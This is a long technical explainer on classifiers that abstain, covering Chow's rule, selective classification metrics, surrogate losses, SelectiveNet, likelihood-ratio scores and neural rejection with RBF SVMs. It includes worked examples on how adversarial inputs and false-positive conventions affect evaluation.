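# Neural Rejection and Learning to Abstain: Trading Accuracy Against False Positives in Classifiers

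## What a reject option is and which errors it trades

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or an email "spam" or "legitimate". An ordinary classifier always picks a class, even for an input that resembles nothing in its training data. A reject option, also called abstention, lets the classifier give no answer. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of the work on it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

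Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, divide such a system into a predictor, which picks the class, and a rejector, which decides whether the answer goes out. Usually the rejector compares a score, a number measuring support for the predicted class, with a fixed threshold θ:

- if the score is at least θ, return the predicted class;
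- if the score is below θ, return nothing.

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits gives probability 0.62 to "7", 0.35 to "1" and the remaining 0.03 to everything else. If the score is the highest probability, it is 0.62. With a threshold of θ = 0.5 the system returns "7", and with θ = 0.8 it rejects the image, although the network's prediction is the same in both cases. Raising the threshold can only add rejections, since any input that fails at 0.5 also fails at 0.8. The score need not be an accurate probability. Hendrickx and colleagues note that it is often enough for the score to rank the inputs correctly.

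Someone has to deal with the inputs a system rejects. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a phishing detector in use at a security company, which looks for fake websites built to steal information such as passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was "uncertain" about some 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. In other systems, the user has to deal with the rejection. Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, imagine a worker who controls a robotic arm with spoken commands. The manufacturer has added a rejector to stop the arm from acting on tampered audio, but did not test it on a wide range of speakers, and it keeps rejecting commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents.

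### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

There are two quite different reasons to reject an input. Hendrickx and colleagues call them ambiguity and novelty.

An ambiguous input lies in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart, like a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. More training data may not help. The pixels may not contain enough information to determine which digit the writer meant, or the model may be too simple to represent the true boundary between the classes, in which case it will keep making mistakes near that boundary.

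A novel input is unlike the training data. The cause may be a broken sensor, a change in the world since training, or an object outside the known classes, such as a frog shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Hendrickx and colleagues also count deliberately misleading inputs as novel.

The two reasons call for different scores. Class probabilities measure how likely the model rates each class relative to the others, and a model can give "cat" a high probability for a picture of a frog. A score that measures resemblance to the training data would catch the frog, but it could easily accept the smudged digit, which looks like many other digits. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy for a rejector that handles both must trade detecting misclassified inputs against detecting foreign ones.

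A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is hard to say at which factor the images became unfamiliar, but a rejector that refused everything at factor 2 would discard about four right answers for each wrong one it stopped. A network can also misclassify an ordinary image, and a rejector that looks for unfamiliar inputs will miss that error. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a rejector by the errors it catches. That seems right for accidental errors, but when someone has deliberately tampered with an input, the defender may want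 to refuse it even if the classifier labels it correctly.

### Clean inputs, adversarial examples and the attacker

A clean input is one that no attacker has altered, though it may still be blurred, mislabelled or hard to classify. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err, typically while a person would still recognise the original class. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on such attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while leaving it readable.

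The perturbation budget ε defines "slightly". The attacker may replace the input *x* with any *x′* whose distance from *x* is at most ε. For images, two common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel value, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance, which combines the changes over the whole image. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so each value could change by at most 3% of its range.

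Tests must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the learned parameters. Biggio and Roli defend this assumption as a worst case, which shows how far performance can fall. Most criminals do not fit it. The US standards agency NIST (2025), describing the phishing study, reports 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples (Apruzzese and colleagues' slides give 9,000), and the attackers had merely cropped, masked or blurred images. White-box tests are still standard for defences because, as NIST notes, researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke.

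According to *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), networks with standard training tend to give high confidence, such as 0.95, to both clean and adversarial inputs. A threshold on that confidence would then accept both.

### One classifier at two thresholds

In an invented example, a classifier receives 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 attacked ones. Without a reject option, it classifies 950 of the clean inputs and 300 of the attacked ones correctly.

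| Outcome | Clean, θ = 0.5 | Clean, θ = 0.8 | Attacked, θ = 0.5 | Attacked, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 930 | 880 | 250 | 150 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | 10 | 350 | 100 |
| Rejected (all) | 40 | 110 | 400 | 750 |
| – would have been right | 20 | 70 | 50 | 150 |
| – would have been wrong | 20 | 40 | 350 | 600 |

Two pairs of measures summarise such a table. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) applies them to language models that may decline a question. The other pair comes from attack detection. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the system rejects, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that it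 rejects.

| Measure | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, clean inputs | 960 / 1,000 = 96% | 890 / 1,000 = 89% |
| Selective risk, clean inputs | 30 / 960 = 3.1% | 10 / 890 = 1.1% |
| Coverage, all inputs | 1,560 / 2,000 = 78% | 1,140 / 2,000 = 57% |
| Selective risk, all inputs | 380 / 1,560 = 24.4% | 110 / 1,140 = 9.6% |
| FPR | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 110 / 1,000 = 11% |
| TPR | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 750 / 1,000 = 75% |

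On clean inputs, coverage and FPR always add up to 100%, so each can be calculated from the other. The higher threshold prevents 270 wrong answers, 250 of them on attacked inputs, but it also makes the classifier refuse 70 more clean inputs, 50 of which it would have answered correctly.

That trade looks good only because half of the inputs are attacked. If 1% of 100,000 inputs are attacked and every rate stays the same, raising the threshold still stops 250 successful attacks, but it refuses 6,930 more clean inputs, of which 1,980 would have been misclassified and 4,950 classified correctly. The mix of inputs does not affect FPR or TPR, but it does affect the overall selective risk, which at θ = 0.5 drops from 24.4% to about 3.5% for the same system.

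The best threshold depends on how much harm errors and refusals cause. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to pose the problem. One maximises coverage subject to a cap on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. To compare rejectors without choosing a threshold, researchers vary θ over a range and measure the area under a curve, either of TPR against FPR (ROC AUC) or of FPR against the threshold (AUC_FPR).

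### What counts as a false positive

In work on rejection, a false positive is a clean input that the classifier declines to label. The term has a different meaning for spam filters and antivirus software, where it refers to a harmless item labeled as harmful. NIST's glossary entry *False Positive* includes this second meaning, describing a security tool that "incorrectly classifies benign content as malicious".

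The two senses of "false positive" differ in a malware detector with a reject option. If the detector confidently labels a harmless program as malware, that is a false positive in the antivirus sense, but for the rejector it is an accepted wrong answer. If the detector rejects a real virus whose author did not try to disguise it from the classifier, that rejection adds to the FPR. The file is dangerous, but it counts as a clean input because nobody altered it to cause an error.

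Rejecting a clean input counts as a false positive even when the classifier would have got it wrong. At θ = 0.8 the system in the table rejects 110 clean inputs, and all 110 count as false positives, although 40 of those rejections prevented an error. Richards and colleagues define the false positive rate as the number of rejected clean inputs divided by the number of clean inputs. Measuring it does not require correct labels or an attack, so the result does not depend on how strong an attack the tester managed to build. The definition also matches the experience of the worker at the robotic arm, who sees a refusal whether or not it prevented an error. But it understates how well a rejector catches ordinary mistakes.

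Other measures do give credit for those 40 rejections. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one, "combined quality", which counts an input as a success if the system accepts it and is right, or rejects it and would have been wrong. On the clean inputs in the table, combined quality is 95% both without a reject option and at θ = 0.5, but falls to 92% at θ = 0.8. TPR has the opposite flaw, because it gives credit for rejecting attacked inputs that the system would have classified correctly. At θ = 0.8, this is true of 150 of the 750 attacked inputs that the system rejects.

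Some papers also swap the labels. Stutz and colleagues call correctly classified clean inputs "positives" and attacked ones "negatives", so a false positive is an attacked input that the system accepts. Their "99% true positive rate" means that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it would have classified correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* follows the same convention with a limit of 5%. This convention also excludes clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong from the denominator. For the system in the table, the share of wrongly refused inputs becomes 20 / 950 = 2.1% at θ = 0.5 and 70 / 950 = 7.4% at θ = 0.8, compared with 4% and 11% under the definition of Richards and colleagues.

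### How security tests score a rejection

Security tests often report a single accuracy figure for each attack strength, which requires counting each rejection as right or wrong. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) count a rejection as an error on clean inputs (ε = 0) and as a success on attacked inputs (ε > 0). Assigning an attacked input to its original correct class also counts as a success. This rule is sensible enough, since a rejection denies a legitimate user an answer but also keeps an attacker from getting the wrong answer they wanted.

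Oddly, under this rule an attack too weak to change any outputs raises accuracy. At θ = 0.8, the system in the table scores 88% on clean inputs, because only the 880 right answers count. Under such an attack, it still gives 880 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 110 rejections, but the rejections now count as successes, so accuracy rises to 99%. The gain equals the FPR. At θ = 0.5, accuracy rises less, from 93% to 97%.

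Under the strong attack in the table, the system at θ = 0.8 has an accuracy of 90%, two points higher than with no attack, but it now gives the right class for only 150 of 1,000 inputs. Without a reject option, the same classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 30%.

Sotgiu and colleagues set their thresholds so that the system rejects 10% of clean inputs, which they call the false rejection rate. A weak attack can therefore raise their accuracy curves by about ten points before it does any damage, and this initial rise doesn't mean the defence has improved. They also report the rejection rate at each attack strength, so readers can correct for this effect. Subtracting the rejection rate from the accuracy gives the share of attacked inputs that still receive the right class. For the table at θ = 0.8, this share is 90% − 75% = 15%.

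A system that rejected every input would score 0% on clean data and 100% under any attack, so accuracy under attack means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

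## Learning when to abstain on uncertain inputs

An operator who can say how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer can calculate the best threshold for refusing in a few lines, as Chow did in the papers that founded the field. But the calculation needs the true probability of each class, which a real classifier can only estimate. Much of the later work is about what to do when those estimates are poor.

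### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. Write p(y | x) for the probability that input x belongs to class y. A classifier that answers y errs with probability 1 − p(y | x), and this is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, which costs 1 − max p(y | x). A rejection costs c whatever the true class is. Rejecting is cheaper when

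1 − max p(y | x) > c, which is the same as max p(y | x) < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, one wrong answer is as bad as ten refusals, and the threshold is 0.9. For the earlier handwritten digit, with probability 0.62 for "7", answering has an expected loss of 0.38 and refusing has a loss of 0.1, so the system should refuse. It should answer only if the loss from refusing is more than 0.38. With two classes, the system never refuses if that loss is 0.5 or more, because the larger of the two probabilities is always at least 0.5.

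The cost c also determines which of the two thresholds in the earlier invented example is better. On its 1,000 clean inputs, the total cost at c = 0.1 is 50 without a reject option, 34 at θ = 0.5 and 21 at θ = 0.8. At c = 0.5, the totals are 50, 50 and 65, so the stricter threshold is worse than having no reject option.

Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss unless rejecting has a lower one. Suppose that missing a skin cancer has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and referring the patient to a doctor 0.1. For a mole with an 8% chance of being malignant, the expected loss is 0.8 for the answer "benign" and 0.92 for "malignant". Both exceed 0.1, so the system should refer the patient, even though it is 92% sure that the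 mole is benign and the simple rule would have accepted that answer.

### Fixing a cost, a coverage or an error rate

Many operators cannot choose a value for c. Errors and rejections may not share a unit, for example if errors cause deaths and rejections take up staff time. These operators can instead cap selective risk or set a minimum coverage, the two formulations mentioned earlier.

Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss for each input. The rejector accepts inputs whose expected loss is below some cut-off and rejects those above it. For inputs at the cut-off, it may have to accept at random with a certain probability.

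An invented population shows how this works:

| Group | Share of inputs | Chance that the best answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 5% |
| C | 15% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 50% |

With c = 0.1, Chow's rule accepts groups A and B. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk is (0.6% + 1.0%) / 80% = 2%. Minimizing selective risk at 80% coverage gives the same rejector, and so does maximizing coverage with selective risk of at most 2%.

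If the cap is 3%, the rejector can also accept about 31% of group C, chosen at random, which raises coverage to 84.7%. The cut-off for a single input is then a 20% chance of error, well above the cap, because the cap applies to the average over all accepted inputs. An operator who confused the two and refused every input with more than a 3% chance of error would also lose group B, and coverage would fall to 60%. Random selection is needed here only because all the inputs in a group share one error probability. When the probabilities vary smoothly from input to input, hardly any inputs fall exactly on the cut-off.

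The formulations respond differently when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose inputs like those in group C replace half of group A, so that the shares become 30%, 20%, 45% and 5%. At a fixed cost of 0.1, the rejector still accepts A and B, but coverage falls to 50% and selective risk rises slightly, to 2.6%. An operator who requires 80% coverage must now accept two thirds of group C, which raises selective risk to 9.1%. The cut-off set by a fixed cost doesn't depend on the population, but the other two do, so someone has to estimate them from data and re-estimate them when the data change.

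Researchers use the equivalence to convert a limit on the rejection rate into a penalty for each rejection. Many training methods need this penalty, but the operator may only know what share of inputs the staff can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) finds the matching penalty by repeatedly training a classifier with the penalty at the middle of a range, then halving the range. *AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. It converts a required coverage into a fixed penalty for each rejected graph using a Lagrange multiplier, which builds a constraint into the quantity to minimise. In tests on five datasets at equal rejection rates, its largest average relative reduction in risk was 16.8%, on the MUTAG dataset.

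### Thresholding a trained network's confidence

The simplest rejector applies Chow's rule to the network's own estimate. The last layer of a classification network usually produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive values that add up to 1. The largest value is the confidence score.

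In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv leave the network as it is and only search for a threshold. Their method takes a trained classifier, a fresh set of labelled examples, a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing that target. It sorts the examples by confidence and tries the middle one's confidence as the threshold. Suppose the classifier accepts n examples at that threshold and gets k of them wrong. The method then finds the largest error rate b that is still compatible with so few mistakes, by solving

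Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of rounds).

The left-hand side is the chance of k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is b. If b is below the target, the next round tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 rounds. It returns a threshold and a bound on the selective risk.

A test on CIFAR-10 used a network with 93.54% accuracy, with about 5,000 images to set the threshold for abstaining and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the check images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 2% target, it answered 84.7% and got 1.49% of those wrong, and with a 5% target, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

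The bounds reported with these results look too tight. In the 1% case, the network made about 31 mistakes on the roughly 3,900 images it accepted when the threshold was set. A network with a true error rate of 1% would make that few mistakes more than one time in ten, but δ was supposed to limit that chance to one in a thousand. Solving the equation gives a bound near 1.5%. The measured errors are still valid, but they don't support 99.9% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%.

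The method works with any confidence score, but a bad score reduces coverage. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax confidence with a score that measures how much the output varies across many runs of the network with random units switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with the other score.

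Softmax confidence can also rank inputs badly. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) cite research in which some networks' confidence was "broken" until the researchers rescaled the logits. Their own networks did better. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the probability of a disease is 0.5, and wrong diagnoses clustered at high entropy for all four diseases studied. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, thresholding entropy is equivalent to thresholding softmax confidence, because entropy and the larger of the two probabilities rank cases by uncertainty in the same order.

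When a classifier's built-in score is poor, one remedy is to learn a new score. Franc and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box and train a second model to predict its loss on each input. As with other scores, these predictions only need to rank the inputs correctly.

### Training a separate rejector

Thresholding assumes that the classifier's confidence is enough to decide when to abstain. Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri argued in 2016 that a threshold on confidence is generally not the best rejector unless the classifier already picks the most probable class for every input, as Mao (2025) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*.

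In one example from the thesis, the inputs are points in a disc. A straight line cuts off one part of the disc, where the labels are coin flips. In the rest, a second line separates the two classes perfectly. A linear classifier can learn the second line, but its confidence grows with distance from that line, so a confidence threshold rejects a strip along it. That strip contains many easy points and misses much of the coin-flip region. A separate linear rejector can learn the first line.

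Such a system should minimise the loss in Chow's rule, which is 1 for an accepted error, c for a rejection and 0 for an accepted correct answer. Neural networks cannot be trained on this loss directly because they learn by following slopes, and it consists of flat steps. Researchers therefore replace it with a surrogate loss, a function that has slopes and ideally reaches its minimum in the same place.

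Peter Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp proposed a loss in 2008 for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier outputs a number f, whose sign is the predicted class. Let z be f times the true label, so z is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is 0 if z is at least 1, 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1, and 1 − az if z is negative, with a = (1 − c)/c. At c = 0.1, a is 9. Moving f from 0 towards +1 lowers the loss by 1 per unit if the true class is +1 and raises it by 9 per unit if it is −1. If the class is +1 with probability p, the move lowers the expected loss only when p > 9(1 − p), or p > 0.9. The best output is therefore +1 when p is above 0.9, −1 when p is below 0.1, and 0 in between, where the system should abstain. This is Chow's rule, but training doesn't require estimating p. One function still both predicts the class and decides when to abstain, so it can fail in the disc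 for the same reason as a confidence threshold.

Cortes and her co-authors trained two functions, a predictor h and a rejector r, where a positive r means "accept". One version of their surrogate, with y for the true label, is

e^(−y·h(x)) · e^(r(x)) + c · e^(−β·r(x)).

The first term is large when the system accepts a wrong answer, and the second is large when it rejects. The constant β has to match the rejection cost c. With the best possible h, the first factor averages 2√(p(1 − p)), and the best r is positive, meaning the system accepts, when this average is below cβ. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the system should switch from rejecting to accepting at p = 0.9, where the average is 0.6, so β must be 6. With the more obvious choice of β = 1, the system would reject every input on which it was less than 99.7% sure.

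### More than two classes

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also minimises the target loss. Setting β = 6 makes the two-class surrogate consistent, but Mao shows why the same construction is often inconsistent with three or more classes. Chow's rule uses only the largest probability, which determines the other probability when there are two classes. With three, the probabilities could be 0.8, 0.2 and 0, or 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Chow's rule gives the same decision in both cases, but the lowest achievable value of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is 0.50 for the first and 0.64 for the second. A rejector that compares this loss with a fixed penalty will treat the two cases differently, and no single β can correct that.

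Mao proved that such joint training has a useful guarantee only if the lowest achievable loss depends on the largest class probability alone, in the right proportion. The mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true class, meets this condition. Its lowest expected value is 1 − max p(y | x), the quantity in Chow's rule. This settled a question that researchers had left open in 2019. Mao's guarantees bound how far the real cost can be from its minimum, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own minimum. They also hold for restricted families of models and for imperfect training.

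Networks are hard to train on the mean absolute error, so Mao also analyses a two-stage method. The first stage trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy. The second freezes it and trains only the rejector, on a loss that equals c·e^(−r(x)) when the classifier is right and e^(r(x)) + c·e^(−r(x)) when it is wrong. If the frozen classifier errs on an input with probability q, the best r is ½ ln(c/q), which is positive when q is less than c. The method therefore learns Chow's rule for any given classifier, so it can be applied to a large model without retraining it. However, a network that has memorised its training images makes almost no errors on them, which leaves the rejector with little to learn from.

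Another approach adds "reject" to the list of classes. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a version whose loss is the cross-entropy for the true class plus 1 − c times the cross-entropy for the reject class. The ideal network gives each real class p(y | x)/(2 − c) and the reject class (1 − c)/(2 − c). For the digit above, at c = 0.1, "7" gets 0.33 and "reject" gets 0.47, so the system abstains. This also agrees with Chow's rule, but a simple model may be unable to represent the ideal solution. In the disc, three linear scores generally produce a wedge-shaped reject region tied to the class boundary, and Mao shows that they cannot match it.

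Mao compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with c = 0.05, averaging three runs:

| Method | Coverage | Error on accepted inputs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class, cross-entropy | 74.0% | 4.30% | 4.48% |
| Reject class, generalised cross-entropy | 71.7% | 3.08% | 3.62% |
| Joint training, mean absolute error | 82.8% | 3.54% | 3.64% |
| Two stages | 77.2% | 2.69% | 3.31% |

The last two costs differ slightly from the 3.79% and 3.22% calculated from the other figures in their rows, but the two-stage method has the lowest cost either way. It also had the lowest cost on the two other image datasets in the thesis.

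The comparison leaves out a plain confidence threshold because earlier work had found it inferior. The older CIFAR-10 result gives reason to doubt that finding. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network answered 78.6% of the images with 0.92% error, for an average cost of about 1.8% at c = 0.05, little more than half the two-stage method's cost. This comparison is rough because the networks and training differed, but the gap is large enough that anyone who trains a rejector should also test a simple threshold on the same network.

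### A network with its own selection output

Geifman and El-Yaniv later built the rejector into the network. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), shared layers turn the input into features, which feed three outputs. The first predicts the class. The second, g, is a number between 0 and 1 used to determine whether the network answers. The third, an auxiliary output, also predicts the class but is used only in training.

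The operator supplies labelled data and a target coverage, such as 80%, but does not specify a cost. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The main loss averages the classification loss over inputs, weighting each by its selection score g, which gives a smooth version of selective risk. It also includes a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall in coverage. Without this penalty, the network could push g towards zero for all but the easiest inputs. The other loss is the auxiliary output's error on every training example. After training, the network answers an input only if g is above 0.5.

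The *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that without the auxiliary output, the network could focus on the fraction of the training data it accepts before it had learned good low-level features, and then overfit that fraction. Even with this output, each new target coverage requires training a new network, and a g that reaches the target on the training data may miss it on new inputs.

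### Rejection by likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a different piece of theory, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. It concerns the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation. Here, one distribution, p_c, describes the inputs that the classifier gets right, and the other, p_w, describes those it gets wrong. By the lemma, the best score is the ratio

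s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among all rejectors that refuse the same share of would-be right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

This agrees with Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio equals the odds that the classifier is right about x, divided by its overall odds of being right. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the overall odds are 19 to 1. An input at Chow's threshold for c = 0.1 has odds of 9 to 1, so its ratio is 9/19, or about 0.47. The ratio and the probability of being right therefore rank all inputs in the same order. The lemma is useful because it suggests new ways to estimate this ranking and shows when the old ones work. Softmax confidence is optimal if it is calibrated, but in modern networks it often isn't. Calibration means that the classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 0.8 confidence, and likewise at every other level.

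The gap between the two largest logits is a more robust score than softmax confidence. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides every logit by the same constant. This can change how softmax confidence ranks the inputs, but it scales every gap by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

Heng and Soh also estimate the ratio from distances. They run labelled training images through the network, record each image's features, and separate the images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. For a new input, their Δ-KNN score compares the distance to the nearest correctly classified images with the distance to the nearest misclassified ones. Δ-MDS does the same with distances to class averages, adjusted for how the features vary.

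They tested the scores on ImageNet with two networks. CLIP matches images to written class names, while EVA learned from ImageNet's own labels. The figures are the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, in per cent:

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 9.08 | 3.32 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 10.5 | 4.00 |
| Gap between top two logits | 4.83 | 2.33 |
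| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 2.60 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit gap | 3.98 | 2.31 |
| Δ-MDS plus logit gap | 4.13 | 2.26 |

Most of the improvement comes from the logit gap, which needs no training data. Adding the best distance score lowers CLIP from 4.83 to 3.98, but EVA only from 2.33 to 2.26. The plain distance score does worse than softmax confidence on both networks, since an unfamiliar image may be easy to classify and a familiar one hard. Its error falls sharply when it compares right answers with wrong ones.

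The scores also help when the test images differ from the training images. On a mixture of photographs and sketches, the average risk for EVA fell from 8.15 with softmax confidence to 5.45 with Δ-MDS plus the logit gap. On Amazon product reviews, the gain was small. Softmax confidence scored 12.2, the logit gap alone was slightly worse at 12.4, and the best combination reached 11.9.

Δ-MDS needs a fair number of labelled examples because it has to estimate averages for every class. With 1% of the ImageNet training data, the risk of its combination with the logit gap rose to 10.5 on CLIP, more than twice that of the logit gap alone. With 10% of the data, the risk fell back to 4.19. Δ-KNN needs far fewer examples. With 0.1% of the data, roughly one image per class, its combination with the logit gap had a risk of 4.81, about the same as the logit gap alone.

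### Why confident errors get through

All these rejectors learn from ordinary inputs and ordinary mistakes. An attacker can look for mistakes of another kind.

Suppose the classifier assigns the image of the "7" a probability of 0.62 for "7" and 0.35 for "1", and the system uses Chow's rule with c = 0.1. An attacker adjusts pixels to raise the probability of "1". When this probability exceeds that of "7", the classifier is wrong, but the rejector still rejects the image because neither probability reaches 0.9. If the attacker continues in the same direction until the probability of "1" reaches 0.97, the rejector accepts the wrong label. The attacker needs no separate method to pass the threshold, because the changes that caused the mistake also raised the score.

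A learned rejector gives an attacker more to target than a softmax threshold does, but it is still vulnerable. The rejector r and SelectiveNet's output g are also functions of the pixels, so an attacker who knows them can search for pixel changes that raise their values. The likelihood ratio relies on a sample of past mistakes, which includes attacked images only if someone added them. The error bound in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, which is false when an attacker chooses inputs to exploit the network.

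The attack succeeds because the network's probability estimate is wrong, not because Chow's rule is flawed. A person would still read the altered image as a "7", so the true probability of "1" is close to zero, and the rule would never accept "1" if it used the true probabilities. A threshold on the network's estimate makes the attack harder only to the extent that an error at 0.9 confidence is harder to find than an error at 0.5.

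## Neural rejection: refusing inputs whose features lie far from the training data

The attack on the "7" could pass the threshold because an ordinary classifier's score for a class can keep growing as an input moves away from the boundary with other classes, even into regions with no training data. Neural rejection (NR) uses a score that falls in those regions because it measures how close an input lies to known examples of a class. To pass the threshold, the altered image must both cross the boundary and resemble the training examples of the wrong class.

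Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, developed the method for iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. The robot's hardware cannot retrain a deep network every time the teacher names a new object. Its vision system therefore keeps a large pre-trained network fixed and retrains only a small classifier on top of it, which is the only part NR changes.

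### From an image to a score

The system works in four steps:

1. The robot crops the object out of the camera image and runs the crop through a network trained on ImageNet.
2. It ignores the network's own answer and keeps the output of the penultimate layer. These 4,096 numbers are the image's features.
3. One support vector machine (SVM) per class gives the features a score. An SVM is a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible margin, in this case one class against all the others.
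4. If the highest score is above zero, the system returns that class. Otherwise it rejects the image, and iCub can ask its teacher for the right name.

The SVMs compare each new input with stored training examples, called support vectors. For features z, the score of class k is

f_k(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b_k.

Here zᵢ is a stored example, yᵢ is +1 if the example belongs to class k and −1 otherwise, and αᵢ is a positive weight learned in training. The exponential is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It is 1 when z equals the stored example and drops towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate that depends on γ. The constant b_k is the bias.

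Suppose there is only one feature, γ is 1, and each of three classes has one training example: a plate at 0, a cup at 3 and a detergent bottle at 6. Training the detergent SVM then gives a weight of 4/3 to the detergent example, 2/3 to each of the other two, and a bias of −1/3. A linear SVM trained on the same data gives the score 2z/3 − 3. Both score +1 at the detergent bottle and −1 at the cup, but they behave very differently beyond the bottle:

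| Feature value | Kernel value for the detergent example | RBF score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| 7.5 | 0.11 | −0.19 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.02 | −0.31 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.33 | 3.67 |

The linear score keeps rising, while the RBF score turns negative about 1.2 beyond the bottle. The cup and plate scores are negative there too, so the system rejects the input. It also rejects an input at 4.5, halfway between the cup and the bottle, where both classes score −0.26. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 shrinks the accepted distance beyond the bottle from 1.2 to 0.7. In open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that may receive inputs from unknown classes, researchers call the way the score falls with distance "compact abating probability".

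### The bias must lie below the threshold

At a feature value of 10, the kernel values are nearly zero, so the score is about equal to the bias of −1/3. With any number of features, the score of each class approaches its bias far from all stored examples. The system therefore rejects far-away inputs only if every class's bias is below the threshold. If the cup's SVM had a bias of +0.2 and the threshold were zero, the system would label everything far from the training data "cup".

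Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved this condition for a threshold of zero, where the region an RBF SVM assigns to its class is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. Ordinary training does not guarantee a negative bias. In one of their examples, a ring-shaped class encloses two others, and its SVM has a positive bias because no examples of other classes surround the ring.

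Such exceptions are rare when each SVM separates one class from all the rest. Across 22 datasets, an average of 98.5% of these SVMs had a negative bias, compared with 50.3% of SVMs that separated one class from one other. This may be because the bias falls as examples of other classes increasingly outnumber those of the class itself. In the one-feature example, with n classes, one training point per class and wide gaps between the points, the bias is (2 − n)/n, which is 0 for two classes, −1/3 for three and −0.8 for ten.

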